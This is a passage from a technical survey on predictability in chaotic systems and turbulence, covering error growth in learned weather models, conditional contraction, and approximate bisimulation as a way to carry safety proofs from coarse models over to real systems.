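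In these equations x stays between about −20 and 20, so a difference in x said to grow "without limit" can reach at most about 40.

### Fast and slow parts

The formula for the prediction time assumes that both the initial error and the tolerance are tiny, and it can be badly wrong for larger errors. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues linked two Lorenz systems, one about ten times as fast as the other. Before linking, the fast system had an exponent of 12.17 and the slow one 0.905. The linked system had an exponent of 11.5, which by the formula would make even its slow part almost impossible to predict.

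In 500 simulated forecasts, the errors grew at about that rate at first. But after roughly two time units, the error in the fast part reached its maximum, and the error in the slow part then grew at a rate close to 0.9. With an exponent of 11.5, the formula predicts that an error in the slow part takes 1.2 time units to grow from a millionth to 1. If the rate instead drops to 0.905 once the error passes 0.01, which is the strength of the fast part's effect on the slow part, the growth takes about 5.9 time units.

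The *finite-size Lyapunov exponent* takes this into account by giving each size of error its own growth rate. In *Predictability in the large*, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996) introduced it for systems with many time scales. In its usual form it is

λ(δ) = ln r / (average time for a difference of size δ to grow to size rδ)

where r is a modest factor such as 2. For very small δ, this equals the ordinary exponent. To get the prediction time, add up the times for each successive doubling from the initial error to the tolerance. The definition registers only growth, so it can't distinguish a marginal system from a contracting one.

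The atmosphere presumably has a very large Lyapunov exponent, because gusts and small eddies change within seconds, yet forecasters can predict the weather for days. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues studied a simplified atmosphere that Lorenz proposed in 1996, with 36 slow variables and 360 fast ones. They found that tiny errors grew at a rate of 9.9, while errors larger than the typical size of the fast variables grew at a rate of about 0.5.

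### When better measurements stop helping

Turbulent flows contain eddies of every size over a wide range. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this makes them unpredictable in a stronger sense than his three-equation system, and Douglas Lilly made a similar argument. Palmer summarizes the argument in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*.

Let T be the time in which the largest eddies turn over. In three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy half as large turns over in about 0.63 times as long. Suppose an error that affects only eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in about one turnover time of the larger eddies. The time it takes to reach the largest eddies is then

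T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …)

This sum never exceeds 2.7T, however many terms it has. An error that starts in eddies a thousandth of the largest size takes 2.68T, and one that starts at a millionth takes 2.70T. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) quote Lorenz's conclusion that the prediction time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". In ordinary chaos, reducing the initial error does lengthen the prediction time, but each extra time unit requires another large improvement in accuracy.

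This argument is not a proof, since it assumes how errors pass from one size to the next. It does lead to a formula that researchers can check in simulations. In turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to the square of its speed. A velocity difference of size δ has already scrambled the eddies slower than δ, so it now grows at the pace of eddies whose speed is about δ. Aurell and colleagues concluded that the growth rate follows an inverse-square law:

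λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ²

where ε is the rate at which the flow receives energy, which on average equals the rate at which it loses energy to friction. The difference δ therefore grows at a rate of about ε/δ, which means that its square grows steadily, and the prediction time is proportional to Δ² − δ₀². If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerance, removing it altogether makes the forecast last only about 1% longer.

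The law stops applying below the size at which viscosity smooths out the flow. Smaller differences grow exponentially, so in principle a forecaster could extend the forecast by reducing the initial error. Valadão and colleagues show how unrealistic this is for wind of 10 metres per second and eddies of about a kilometre, where the Reynolds number is around a billion. The slowest eddies then move at about 6 centimetres per second. To extend the forecast by 100 seconds, one turnover time of the largest eddies, the initial error would have to be smaller than that speed by a factor with more than 13,000 digits.

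### Thermal noise and disturbances that fade

Valadão and colleagues tested the inverse-square law in a *shell model*, which replaces the fluid with a chain of velocities, one for each eddy size, where each size is half the one before. The model has no spatial layout, but energy passes from size to size much as it does in real turbulence. They used 23 sizes for one fluid and 28 for another with a hundredth of the viscosity. Very small differences grew at a constant rate, which was faster in the less viscous fluid. The growth rate of larger differences followed the same inverse-square curve in both fluids.

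They then added thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules. This time the two copies started in identical states but received different noise. The noise soon made them differ, and chaos amplified the difference until it was as large as the speed of the smallest eddies. After that, the difference followed the same curve as before.

The early stages are very short. According to their formula, at a Reynolds number of a billion, noise a billion times weaker than the smallest eddies would grow to match their strength in less than a thousandth of T. Even with perfect equations and a perfect measurement of the flow, a forecaster would lose track of the largest eddies after a time comparable to T, unless the forecaster also knew how every molecule would move.

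Some disturbances shrink before they grow. Valadão and colleagues disturbed only motions so small that viscosity quickly damps them, and followed the typical size of the disturbance over 1,000 runs. It fell for about 8.5 turnover times of the smallest eddies, then grew exponentially. When the disturbed motions were very small, the fall was several orders of magnitude. This is the reverse of the earlier examples in which a contracting system first enlarges a difference. A test that disturbs only fine details and stops while the effect is still fading could make a chaotic system look like a contracting one.

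With thermal noise, the disturbance faded only to the level of the noise, and the copies then separated just as they would have without the disturbance. A butterfly's wingbeat could therefore change the weather in theory, but viscosity may first weaken it until nobody could distinguish its effect from that of thermal noise.

### Leaving out the small scales

No weather model can include the smallest eddies. Whether a coarse forecast stays accurate beyond the first few seconds depends largely on feedback. Boffetta and colleagues compared full systems with models that omit the small scales, using three examples.

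The first was a set of particles drifting in a flow with large and small eddies that did not interact with each other. A model with only the large eddies was wrong about how particles separate when they are very close together. For larger separations, it gave nearly the right growth rate, and its rate of long-term spreading was right.

The second example was Lorenz's simplified atmosphere, in which the slow variables drive the fast ones and the fast ones affect them in turn. Deleting the fast variables ruined the forecast, even for large errors. Replacing them with random noise that had the right distribution and timing worked no better. The noise fluctuates independently of the slow variables, whereas the real fast variables follow them closely.

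Boffetta and colleagues found a simple replacement for the fast variables that did work. For each slow variable, they replaced the combined effect of its fast variables with a constant times the slow variable itself, and they fitted the constant to simulations of the full system. This term acts like extra friction, as the fast variables do on average. With it, large errors grew at the same rate as in the full system.

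The third example was a shell model with 24 sizes of eddy. The coarse versions kept only the largest 9, 15 or 20 sizes and added extra friction to the smallest two of those. All three versions gave the right growth rate for large errors, and keeping more sizes improved only the growth rate for small ones. The friction had to depend on the current speed of the eddies, because a fixed amount could make the simulation blow up.

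The model still has to be good enough. In all these examples, success means that a large forecast error grows no faster than it would in the full system. Even the best coarse model of a turbulent flow has a finite prediction time.

### Statistics that survive chaos

Beyond the prediction time, a model can still be right about averages. In the Lorenz equations, nobody can predict whether x will be positive at time 1,000, but over a long run it is positive half the time. The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so neither sign is favoured. A small error in the parameter 28 makes the forecast of x fail sooner, but it doesn't break this symmetry, so x is still positive half the time.

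Boffetta and colleagues report that small, generic errors in the equations of a chaotic system do not strongly change its averages. In the shell model of Valadão and colleagues, thermal noise completely changed the course of individual runs but not the average energy of eddies in the range where the inverse-square law applies. According to Lorenz, a model without the small scales can reproduce the general character of El Niño, the irregular warming of the Pacific. To forecast a particular El Niño, though, the model has to represent the effects of the small scales in some suitable way.

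A safety specification can use this by stating its limits as statistics. For example, the claim that wind at an airport exceeds 20 metres per second on fewer than 1% of days may hold for both the model and the real atmosphere long after their trajectories have separated. No model can support a claim a year ahead that the wind will stay below that speed on a particular day, because that claim is about one trajectory. Limits that hold for every state the system can reach also remain valid, as they did for Ueda's oscillator.

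The usual justification for trusting a model's averages is *shadowing*. If almost every real trajectory stays close to a model trajectory with a slightly different starting point, the two systems must have similar averages. But Boffetta and colleagues point out that mathematicians have proved this only in special cases, and that averages sometimes change drastically.

Repeatedly multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by 4 and keeping only the part after the decimal point produces a chaotic sequence with an average of 0.5. Boffetta and colleagues describe a version of this rule that differs by at most about 0.08, and only in a twelfth of the range. The change makes 2/3 a stable resting state. Almost every sequence still looks chaotic for a while, then falls into the altered region and settles at 2/3, which becomes the new average. If the altered region is narrower, the chaotic phase lasts longer,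 so a test of any fixed length could miss the change. A proof about averages must therefore separately show that they are insensitive to the omitted detail.

### Learned weather models

Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat physics-based forecasts on many measures while using a small fraction of the computing power, but their errors grow differently. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave one such model, Pangu-Weather, slightly different starting states, and the differences grew very slowly. According to LMU Munich, Craig's university, the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

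In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig extended their earlier test to six learned models. They began each forecast with differences a thousandth as large as the usual uncertainty about the weather. In a detailed physics-based model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly in areas of heavy rain. After two days the energy was doubling about once a day. Coarser versions of that model had a prediction limit of 12 to 13 days.

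Pangu-Weather and a much larger model, Aurora, had the slow growth rate from the start and showed no sign of a limit. The other four models showed some fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rain. The noise probably comes from rounding on graphics processors. In two of the models, it disappeared when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor instead.

Some newer models generate a range of possible forecasts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them from a single starting date. In all four, the differences between forecasts shifted towards larger scales over time, as they should. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks. At scales of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the expected spread and stayed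 below the expected level. The other three already had about as much spread at that scale as the physics-based forecasts, whose spread was at its maximum, so the test could not show whether they amplify tiny differences correctly.

Selz and Craig suspect that the training data causes the slow growth. The records of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in their test, so a network cannot learn from them how tiny differences grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same slow growth in networks trained on simulations, which have no measurement errors. They attribute it instead to coarse data, which leaves out small scales, short times and some variables.

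The paper's cleanest evidence comes from another version of Lorenz's simplified atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Twelve networks had the same design and training objective, and differed only in which variables their training data included and how far apart in time the samples were. The network with the coarsest data had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the correct value. The network with complete data had roughly the right exponent, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

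Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour version, small differences grew quickly and spread to larger scales, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from applying an imperfect network 24 times as often. Some of the fast growth was also unphysical, since the smallest scales ended up with more variation than the weather records contain.

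They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction in reverse makes small errors grow extremely fast. Yet a network trained on coarse data could usefully reconstruct past weather for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forecasts. When they trained networks on complete data from the simplified atmosphere, the backward predictions blew up, as they must under the equations.

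The explanation resembles the fitted friction of Boffetta and colleagues. A network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small scales on the large ones, but not the fast error growth they cause. This improves its forecasts but makes its dynamics too stable. Using such a network's exponent for the real system could overestimate the prediction time several times over. Good forecasts would not reveal the mistake, because everyday forecasts start with large errors, and errors of that size grow at realistic rates in the learned models. For the same reason, Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing effect harms ordinary forecasts, though it might matter in rare weather patterns.

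Statistics are again easier to reproduce than trajectories. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that networks trained on the coarse output of detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce their main climate statistics. They also point to simple learned models that lack some variables and respond wrongly when the outside forcing changes. This is a concern for any network used to project a warmer climate.

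## Can coarse variables determine the fine ones in a chaotic system?

Chaos makes two copies of a system separate when every variable is free to differ. If the copies have the same coarse variables at every moment, their fine variables may still converge. Call the coarse variables p and the fine ones q:

rate of change of p = F(p, q)

rate of change of q = G(p, q)

We can record the history of p in the real system, then run a copy of the second equation alone, using the recorded p as input and starting from the wrong q. The fine part is *conditionally contracting* if any two such copies approach each other at least exponentially fast, whatever fine states they start from. Tsukamoto and colleagues give a general theorem of this kind under the name *partial contraction*. It treats some variables as given functions of time and tests only the rest for contraction.

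Engineers use contraction to estimate what they can't measure. An *observer* is a program that runs a copy of a system's equations and corrects it with measurements. Jouffroy and Fossen prove that an observer's estimate converges to the real state. They do this by writing down one contracting system that has both the estimate and the real state as trajectories.

### The Lorenz equations driven by x

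Take two copies of the Lorenz equations for y and z, the temperature differences, and give both the same history of x, the speed of circulation. Let Y and Z be the differences between the copies in y and z:

rate of change of Y = −Y − x·Z

rate of change of Z = x·Y − (8/3)Z

1. The squared distance between the copies is D² = Y² + Z². Its rate of change is 2Y(−Y − x·Z) + 2Z(x·Y − (8/3)Z).
2. The cross terms −2xYZ and +2xYZ cancel, which leaves −2Y² − (16/3)Z².
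3. This is at most −2D², so D(t) ≤ e^(−t) D(0).

The fine part therefore contracts at rate 1 in ordinary distance. In the full system, an error of a millionth grows to 1 in 15.3 time units. Over the same period, a copy of the fine part that receives the true x reduces an error of 1 to less than a millionth.

Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll reported this convergence from simulations in 1990. Balmforth, Tresser and colleagues (1997), in *Master-slave synchronization and the Lorenz equations*, recall that it caused some surprise, and credit the proof to He and Vaidya. They point out that the proof works for any signal x(t), even one that the Lorenz equations could never produce, because x drops out in step 2.

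The copy also stays close to the real y and z when the x it receives is slightly wrong. A similar cancellation shows that, whatever x does, the real y and z end up within about 29 of the point y = 0, z = 28. An error of ε in x therefore disturbs the copy's equations by at most 29ε. Because the contraction rate is 1, the copy's error in y and z settles at 29ε or less, which is 0.29 or less if x is wrong by up to 0.01.

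So y and z contract when x is given, with a gain of at most 29. The remaining variable, x, contracts at rate 10 when y is given, with a gain of 1. Feedback between these two stable parts makes the system chaotic. The product of the two bounds is 29, far above the small-gain limit of 1. Sharper bounds could not bring the product below 1, because the whole system would then contract, which a chaotic system cannot do.

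### Which variables are enough

Researchers often cannot prove conditional contraction, so they measure an average instead. The *conditional Lyapunov exponent* is the long-run average exponential growth rate of a tiny difference in the fine variables while the coarse variables stay identical. If it is negative, small fine-scale differences eventually die out. If no variables are kept identical, it is the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz equations with x kept identical, it is at most −1.

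A history of y is also enough to determine x and z. Two copies that receive the same y converge in x at rate 10. The remaining difference in x disturbs z in proportion to y, but this disturbance dies away because y stays bounded in the Lorenz equations. Balmforth and colleagues note that, unlike the result for x, this one does not hold for every possible signal.

A history of z does not determine x and y. When z is given, the equations for x and y are linear, so a copy that starts with both variables 1% too large stays 1% too large. A copy that starts with both signs wrong keeps them wrong. Balmforth and colleagues show that the two conditional exponents, where they exist, are zero and −11, so this is a marginal case.

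They also found errors in the earlier literature. Several publications had reported a positive exponent for the system with z given. Another, which supplied z only at regular intervals, had reported negative exponents and apparently convincing convergence. The symmetry between (x, y) and (−x, −y) rules out that convergence, since both solutions have exactly the same z.

### Two-dimensional flow

Weather forecasters face the same problem on a much larger scale. They measure the large movements of the air and have to infer the small ones, usually by *data assimilation*, which *On a system of equations arising in meteorology* (2026) describes as nudging a model's trajectory towards measurements.

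Mathematicians describe a flow in a box as a sum of waves of different lengths, called *modes*. Ciprian Foias and Giovanni Prodi proved that in two-dimensional flow a finite number of the longest waves, called *determining modes*, control all the others in the long run. Cheskidov and Dai (2021) explain in *The number of degrees of freedom for the 2D Navier-Stokes equation* that if the determining modes of two flows under the same force converge, so do the whole flows.

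The number of determining modes depends on the Grashof number G, which compares the force that drives the flow with the fluid's viscosity. An earlier upper bound was proportional to G. Cheskidov and Dai proved one proportional to G^(2/3) for flows whose eddies fill the whole region at every size. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound from a million modes to 10,000 when G is a million. They also cite numerical evidence that the true number grows more slowly than the theory predicts.

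Inubushi and Caulfield (2025), in *Dimensional dependence of synchronisation in turbulence*, found that very few waves were enough to determine the rest of a simulated two-dimensional flow. The flow was driven by a wave-shaped force that repeated four times across the box. They continuously copied the flow's long waves into a second simulation, which started with no short waves and computed the rest itself. When they copied every wave longer than a quarter of the box, about two dozen of the several thousand in the simulation, the error shrank exponentially. When they copied only those longer than a third of the box, it did not. The conditional exponent changed sign between the same two cases.

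### Turbulence in three dimensions

The theory is weaker for three-dimensional flow. Cheskidov, Dai and Kavlie (2015) wrote in *Determining modes for the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that nobody knew whether a finite number of determining modes exists. They proved that each flow has a number of determining modes that changes over time. The average of this number is bounded, but the number becomes infinite if the solution breaks down.

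The evidence for a fixed threshold comes from simulations. In 2005 Kyo Yoshida, Junji Yamaguchi and Yukio Kaneda ran two simulations of turbulence with different small eddies. After every time step, they replaced the long waves of the second simulation with those of the first. Inubushi, Saiki and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Data Assimilation in Navier–Stokes Turbulence with Transverse Lyapunov Exponents*, describe the method and the result. The small eddies of the second simulation converged to those of the first if the copied waves included every wavenumber up to about

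k = 0.2/η

The wavenumber k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and η is the *Kolmogorov length*, roughly the size at which viscosity smooths out the flow. The threshold corresponds to a wavelength of about 31η. A grid needs a point every half wavelength, or about every 16η, to record such a wave.

Lalescu, Meneveau and Eyink (2012), in *Synchronization of Chaos in Fully-Developed Turbulence*, repeated the test at five resolutions, the finest with 768 × 256 × 256 grid points. They scrambled the small eddies by shifting every short wave at random, then measured the error, which fell exponentially until it reached the computer's rounding error. The decay rate increased with the number of copied waves, and a straight line through the measured rates reached zero at a cut-off of 0.15/η, or a grid spacing of about 21η. The two thresholds are not exactly comparable, because Lalescu and colleagues applied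 the cut-off to each direction separately and so also copied some shorter diagonal waves.

Inubushi and colleagues calculated the conditional exponent directly and found that it was positive for thresholds below about 0.2/η and negative above. In their test runs, the error failed to shrink at 0.17/η and 0.20/η but shrank exponentially at 0.23/η. At a higher Reynolds number, the exponent changed sign at a slightly larger multiple of 1/η. With many more waves copied, the exponent approached the value that viscosity alone would produce, so viscosity makes the smallest eddies converge.

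The threshold also depends on how the flow is driven. Li, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The conditional Lyapunov exponents and synchronisation of rotating turbulent flows*, simulated turbulence in a rotating box. When a fixed wave-shaped force drove the flow, rotation did not change the threshold measured in units of 1/η. When the force supplied energy at a constant rate, strong rotation lowered the threshold considerably.

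In each case, the fastest-growing disturbance had most of its energy near the threshold. *Intrinsic relationship between synchronisation thresholds and Lyapunov vectors* (2024) investigates this link. A plausible explanation is that copying all the waves in which disturbances can grow leaves only waves in which they decay.

Inubushi and Caulfield use this to explain why two and three dimensions differ so much. In three dimensions, an eddy mostly creates eddies a little over half its size, which create smaller ones in turn. They compare this to a game of telephone, in which chaos garbles the message at every step. If the copied waves stop far short of the threshold, too little of the information survives. In two dimensions, large eddies affect much smaller ones directly. They consider the two-dimensional part more speculative, and they studied only one type of two-dimensional flow.

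In practice, meeting the three-dimensional threshold requires very closely spaced measurements. For the 10-metre-per-second wind described earlier, η is roughly 0.2 millimetres. Reconstructing the smallest eddies would take a measurement every 3 or 4 millimetres, or tens of millions of points in each cubic metre of air.

### What a safety proof can use

Conditional contraction can extend a safety proof to variables that its model omits. Suppose a controller keeps the Lorenz variable x between −0.1 and 0.1, and the safety specification limits y and z. If x were zero, y and z would decay to zero at a rate of at least 1. A non-zero x adds a push of 28x, which is at most 2.8 in size, and its other effects on the distance from zero cancel as before. So y and z end up within 2.8 of zero, and a verifier that has proved the limit on x can establish this without simulating them.

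The same reasoning would apply to a fluid above the resolution threshold. A proof that restricts the possible large-scale histories also restricts the small-scale states, once the effect of the starting state has faded. This takes time because it takes a history, not just a single snapshot, to determine the fine state. Lalescu and colleagues estimate that when wavenumbers up to about 0.25/η are given, the error falls to a thousandth after about 50 turnover times of the smallest eddies.

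For fluids, however, the evidence is mostly a measured exponent, which is weaker than a proof of contraction because it is an average over a long run and describes only tiny differences. Li and colleagues found that the growth rate fluctuates around this average, and fluctuates more when the flow rotates faster. Fine-scale differences could therefore grow for a while before they shrink, and a proof would need to bound that growth.

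The method also requires the actual coarse history. A coarse model only predicts that history, and in a chaotic system the prediction eventually fails. If a copy of y and z receives the wrong x, it converges to the wrong values. Lalescu and colleagues left open whether small eddies would converge if the large-scale data came from a coarse simulation instead of the full flow. In related work that Li and colleagues review, the coarse simulation used different equations from the full one. The two simulations never matched completely, although tuning the coarse model reduced the error.

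Knowing the fine state also doesn't make the future predictable. Reconstruction gives a forecast a better starting state, but it doesn't slow the growth of errors afterwards. Suppose measurements of x give y and z to within a millionth. Once the measurements stop, the forecast's x can differ from the true x again, and the error reaches 1 about 15 time units later.

Below the threshold, many fine states are compatible with the same coarse history. That history may still carry some information about the fine state, since Li and colleagues cite simulations in which regions of strong rotation matched better than the rest of the flow. But a proof needs a separate argument to exclude any particular fine state. In the Lorenz equations, for example, even a perfect, endless record of z is compatible with both directions of circulation, so it can't rule out the unsafe one.

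## When does a safety proof on a coarse model hold for the real system?

A verifier that checks a coarse model proves something about the model. The result carries over to the real system if the model keeps far enough away from the *unsafe set*, the states that the safety specification forbids. The argument has three premises:

1. Every trajectory of the coarse model stays at least a margin m away from the unsafe set.
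2. The deviation never exceeds b during the period that the proof covers.
3. b is smaller than m.

The real values of the coarse variables therefore never enter the unsafe set. If they did, the model's state at that moment would be within b of an unsafe state, which premise 1 rules out. The conclusion doesn't cover harm in variables that the model omits.

Premise 1 concerns only the model, so a verifier can prove it, as long as the proof covers every permitted starting state and input. Premise 2 needs a contraction rate or a gain, which also comes from analysing the model, and a limit on the mismatch, which requires evidence about the real system. For a contracting model that starts in the right state, b is δ/c, the largest mismatch divided by the contraction rate. Premise 3 only compares b with the margin, but both must use the same measure of distance. If the contraction rate comes from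 a weighted metric and the margin is in ordinary units, b must include the overshoot constant.

This also means that a world model's conservative band is wide enough if it extends b beyond the prediction on every side. Dalrymple and colleagues left the required width open.

The limit on the mismatch often holds only in part of the state space, so the proof must also show that the real state stays in that part. It can use the limit to show this without being circular if the state changes continuously. For example, the earlier system with rate of change −x + 0.1(1 + x²) has a coarse model that leaves out the second term and contracts at rate 1. If both start at zero, the model stays there. While the real x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the mismatch is at most 0.125, so the deviation is at most 0.125 too. To leave this range, x would first have to reach one of its ends, where the deviation would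 be 0.5, so x never leaves. The same reasoning fails for the range from −10 to 10, where the mismatch can reach 10.1, and for any state that can jump.

### Rounding a continuous model to a finite one

A continuous model has infinitely many states, so a verifier can't check them one at a time. One remedy is a *symbolic model*, a finite-state approximation that an algorithm can search exhaustively. Building one involves laying a grid over the states, following the continuous model from each grid point for a fixed time under each input, and rounding the result to the nearest grid point. This gives a finite list of moves between grid points.

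Rounding adds a new error at every step. Suppose the continuous model contracts at rate 1 per second, each step lasts 1 second, and rounding moves a state by at most 0.1. If the continuous and symbolic states are within ε of each other at the start of a step, contraction shrinks the distance to at most 0.368ε, and rounding then adds up to 0.1. The distance is still at most ε if

0.368ε + 0.1 ≤ ε

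The smallest ε that satisfies this is 0.1/0.632, or about 0.158. The symbolic model therefore stays within 0.158 of the continuous one at every step. If the real system can deviate from the continuous model by up to another 0.05, the verifier has to show that the symbolic model stays more than 0.208 away from the unsafe set.

Shorter steps make the tolerance larger, because the old error has less time to shrink before rounding adds a new one. The tolerance is 1.05 with steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.105 with steps of 3 seconds.

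### Approximate bisimulation

The relation between the two models in this example is an *approximate bisimulation*. Computer scientists developed the exact version in the 1980s to show that two systems behave identically. In the approximate version, two systems are equivalent with tolerance ε if someone can list pairs of states, one from each system, such that:

- the outputs of the two states in a pair differ by at most ε;
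- for every move of the first system, the second has a move that takes them to another pair on the list;
- the same holds with the two systems exchanged;
- every state of each system appears in at least one pair.

Each move leads to another pair on the list, so the outputs stay within ε of each other indefinitely.

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, proved that every incrementally stable control system has a symbolic model of any chosen precision. The builder of the model can use any step length τ, grid spacing η and input precision μ that satisfy

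β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ ε

Here β(ε, τ) is the incremental stability bound after time τ for two trajectories that start ε apart. The term μ accounts for the error from replacing the infinitely many input signals with a shorter list, and η/2 is the rounding error. Because β falls to zero over time, a long enough step makes it smaller than ε, and small enough values of μ and η then satisfy the inequality. The proof pairs each continuous state with every grid point within ε and repeats the rounding calculation. If the range of states is bounded, the symbolic model is finite.

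Finding the shorter list of inputs can be hard because it requires knowing which states the system can reach. Digital controllers usually hold each input constant for a whole step, which makes this easier. If the system is also incrementally ISS, the builder can round the inputs to a grid of spacing μ, and the gain γ(μ) replaces μ in the inequality.

Pola and colleagues modelled a heavily damped pendulum with 25 states, using steps of 2 seconds and a tolerance of 0.25. Their calculation assumes that differences shrink faster than they do. Under their bound, 6.17·e^(−2.08t) times the initial difference, a difference of 0.25 shrinks to at most 0.024 in one step. But near the hanging position, the pendulum's equation has eigenvalues of about −0.35 and −5.65, so a difference of 0.25 in the angle is still about 0.13 after 2 seconds. With the same grid, the inequality then requires a tolerance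 of more than 0.5. The theorem still holds, and the trajectory they simulated did stay within 0.25 at each step, but the 25-state model doesn't guarantee this.

Pola and colleagues also show that the stability assumption is close to necessary. Suppose x changes at a rate equal to x. A countable set of symbols is too small to give each real number its own, so two different starting values must share a symbol. Their trajectories separate exponentially until they are more than 2ε apart, and no single output can then be within ε of both.

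### The number of states

The main drawback is the number of states. With a rounding error of 0.1, grid points are 0.2 apart, so a variable that ranges over 10 units takes 50 values. Two such variables need 2,500 states, and six need 50⁶, or about 16 billion. Reducing the tolerance from 0.158 to 0.0158 would take a grid ten times finer in every direction, which for six variables means a million times as many states.

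Weak contraction can require a symbolic model with many states even when the system has few variables. *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) models a two-variable voltage converter that contracts so slowly that the rounding error must be at most 1/145 of the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.026, the symbolic model has 642,001 states, although it covers a region of only 0.4 by 0.1 units. Building it and finding a controller still took less than a minute.

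*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-uniform grid, with a tolerance that varies from place to place and cells adapted to the dynamics. In one two-variable example, this grid had 171 states, compared with 400 in an earlier uniform grid. But a program has to check that the cells fit together correctly, and the time this takes rises steeply with the number of variables.

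### Switching, disturbances and networks

The voltage converter works by switching between two circuits. Switching between stable systems can make differences grow, as an earlier example showed. Girard and colleagues therefore require either one Lyapunov function that proves incremental stability for every mode, or a minimum time between switches. If they use a minimum time, the symbolic state also includes the current mode and the time since the last switch. They tested this second approach on a system that becomes unstable if it changes mode every time unit, requiring at least two time units between switches. The symbolic model had 7,696,008 states and a tolerance of 0.34.

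Systems with disturbances, such as wind, need a different definition of approximate bisimulation. The ordinary definition only requires that a matching move exist, and a move includes both the controller's action and the disturbance. A plan could therefore pass the test because it works in calm air, even though the controller can't choose the wind. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Pola and Tabuada, 2007) uses an *alternating* version, which requires that for each control action in one system, the other has an action that keeps the two close whatever the disturbance. The paper proves that incrementally stable systems with disturbances have symbolic models that satisfy this stronger definition.

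When the system has random noise, the tolerance may apply only on average. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026), for example, uses a definition that bounds an expected error, so a single run can exceed the tolerance.

*Compositional Symbolic Models for Networks of Incrementally Stable Control Systems* (Pola, Pepe and Di Benedetto, 2014) builds a separate symbolic model of each part of a network. If the parts are incrementally ISS and every group of parts linked by feedback meets a small-gain condition, the connected models approximate the whole network to any chosen precision. The small-gain condition is again that a spectral radius is below 1.

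Suppose each of the six variables above is a separate part whose next value depends on its own value and two of the others. A table of one part's moves then needs 50³ = 125,000 entries for each input, so the six tables need 750,000 entries instead of 16 billion. Feedback may require a finer grid, and the verifier may still have to search combinations of all six variables if the specification involves them all. Some algorithms build only the combinations they need during the search.

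### Without incremental stability

If trajectories don't converge, rounding errors accumulate. With the same 1-second steps and rounding error of 0.1, and counting the rounding of the starting state, the total error after ten steps is at most 0.158 if differences shrink at rate 1. It can reach 1.1 if differences stay constant, and about 3,500 if they grow at rate 1. With a safety margin of 1, a proof can cover eight steps if differences stay constant, but only one if they grow. Covering eight steps in the growing case would require a grid about a thousand times finer in every variable.

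A proof over a limited time can still use a finite model. Coppola and colleagues take a system that doubles x at each step. If x can be any number from 1 upwards, no symbolic model has a fixed tolerance. If only values from 1 to 16 matter, 16 states are enough for a tolerance of 1, because every trajectory leaves the range within five steps. The cells near 1 are an eighth as wide as those near 16 because differences double at each step. More generally, they prove that such models exist if differences grow by at most a limited factor and every trajectory either settles at one resting state or leaves the region of interest.

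*A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robot arms. It uses an exact, finite model for plans of fixed length and an approximately bisimilar model for plans of unlimited length. The approximate model's error bound has 1 − ρ in a denominator, where ρ is the spectral radius of the system's matrix, so the bound becomes useless as the system approaches marginal stability.

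Another approach requires matching in only one direction. In a *one-sided overapproximation*, the symbolic model can do everything the real system can, and possibly more. Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010) proved in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* that such a model exists for any smooth control system on a bounded region. The proof needs only a limit on how far two trajectories can separate during one step. The symbolic model then has a move to every grid point that the real system might be near, not just to the closest one.

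Their example is a vehicle that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Two vehicles that face slightly different directions drift apart under identical commands, so the system is not incrementally stable. The distance between them grows by at most a factor of 1 + 1.267t in t seconds, or 1.38 over a step of 0.3 seconds. With a tolerance and grid spacing of 0.2, each command leads to all of the 64 to 125 grid points within 0.476 of the calculated position and direction.

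The errors don't accumulate, because the controller measures the vehicle's state after every step and continues from a nearby grid point. This feedback limits the errors, as contraction does in the other method, and the controller can keep the vehicle in the target area indefinitely. Without new measurements, the set of possible positions would grow at every step.

The extra moves can cause false alarms. A gap of half a unit between two obstacles would look impassable in this model, even if the real vehicle could drive through it. When a one-sided model fails the check, the real system may be unsafe, or the failure may come only from the model's extra moves. An approximate bisimulation is more informative, because if the symbolic model enters the unsafe set by more than the tolerance, the continuous system enters it too.

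| Method | Requirement | Duration of the guarantee | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate bisimulation | Incremental stability | Unlimited | A violation deeper than the tolerance is real |
| One-sided overapproximation | A limit on growth during one step | Unlimited if the check succeeds | The system may still be safe |
| Accumulated error bound | A limit on growth over the whole period | A fixed number of steps | A violation deeper than the accumulated error is real |

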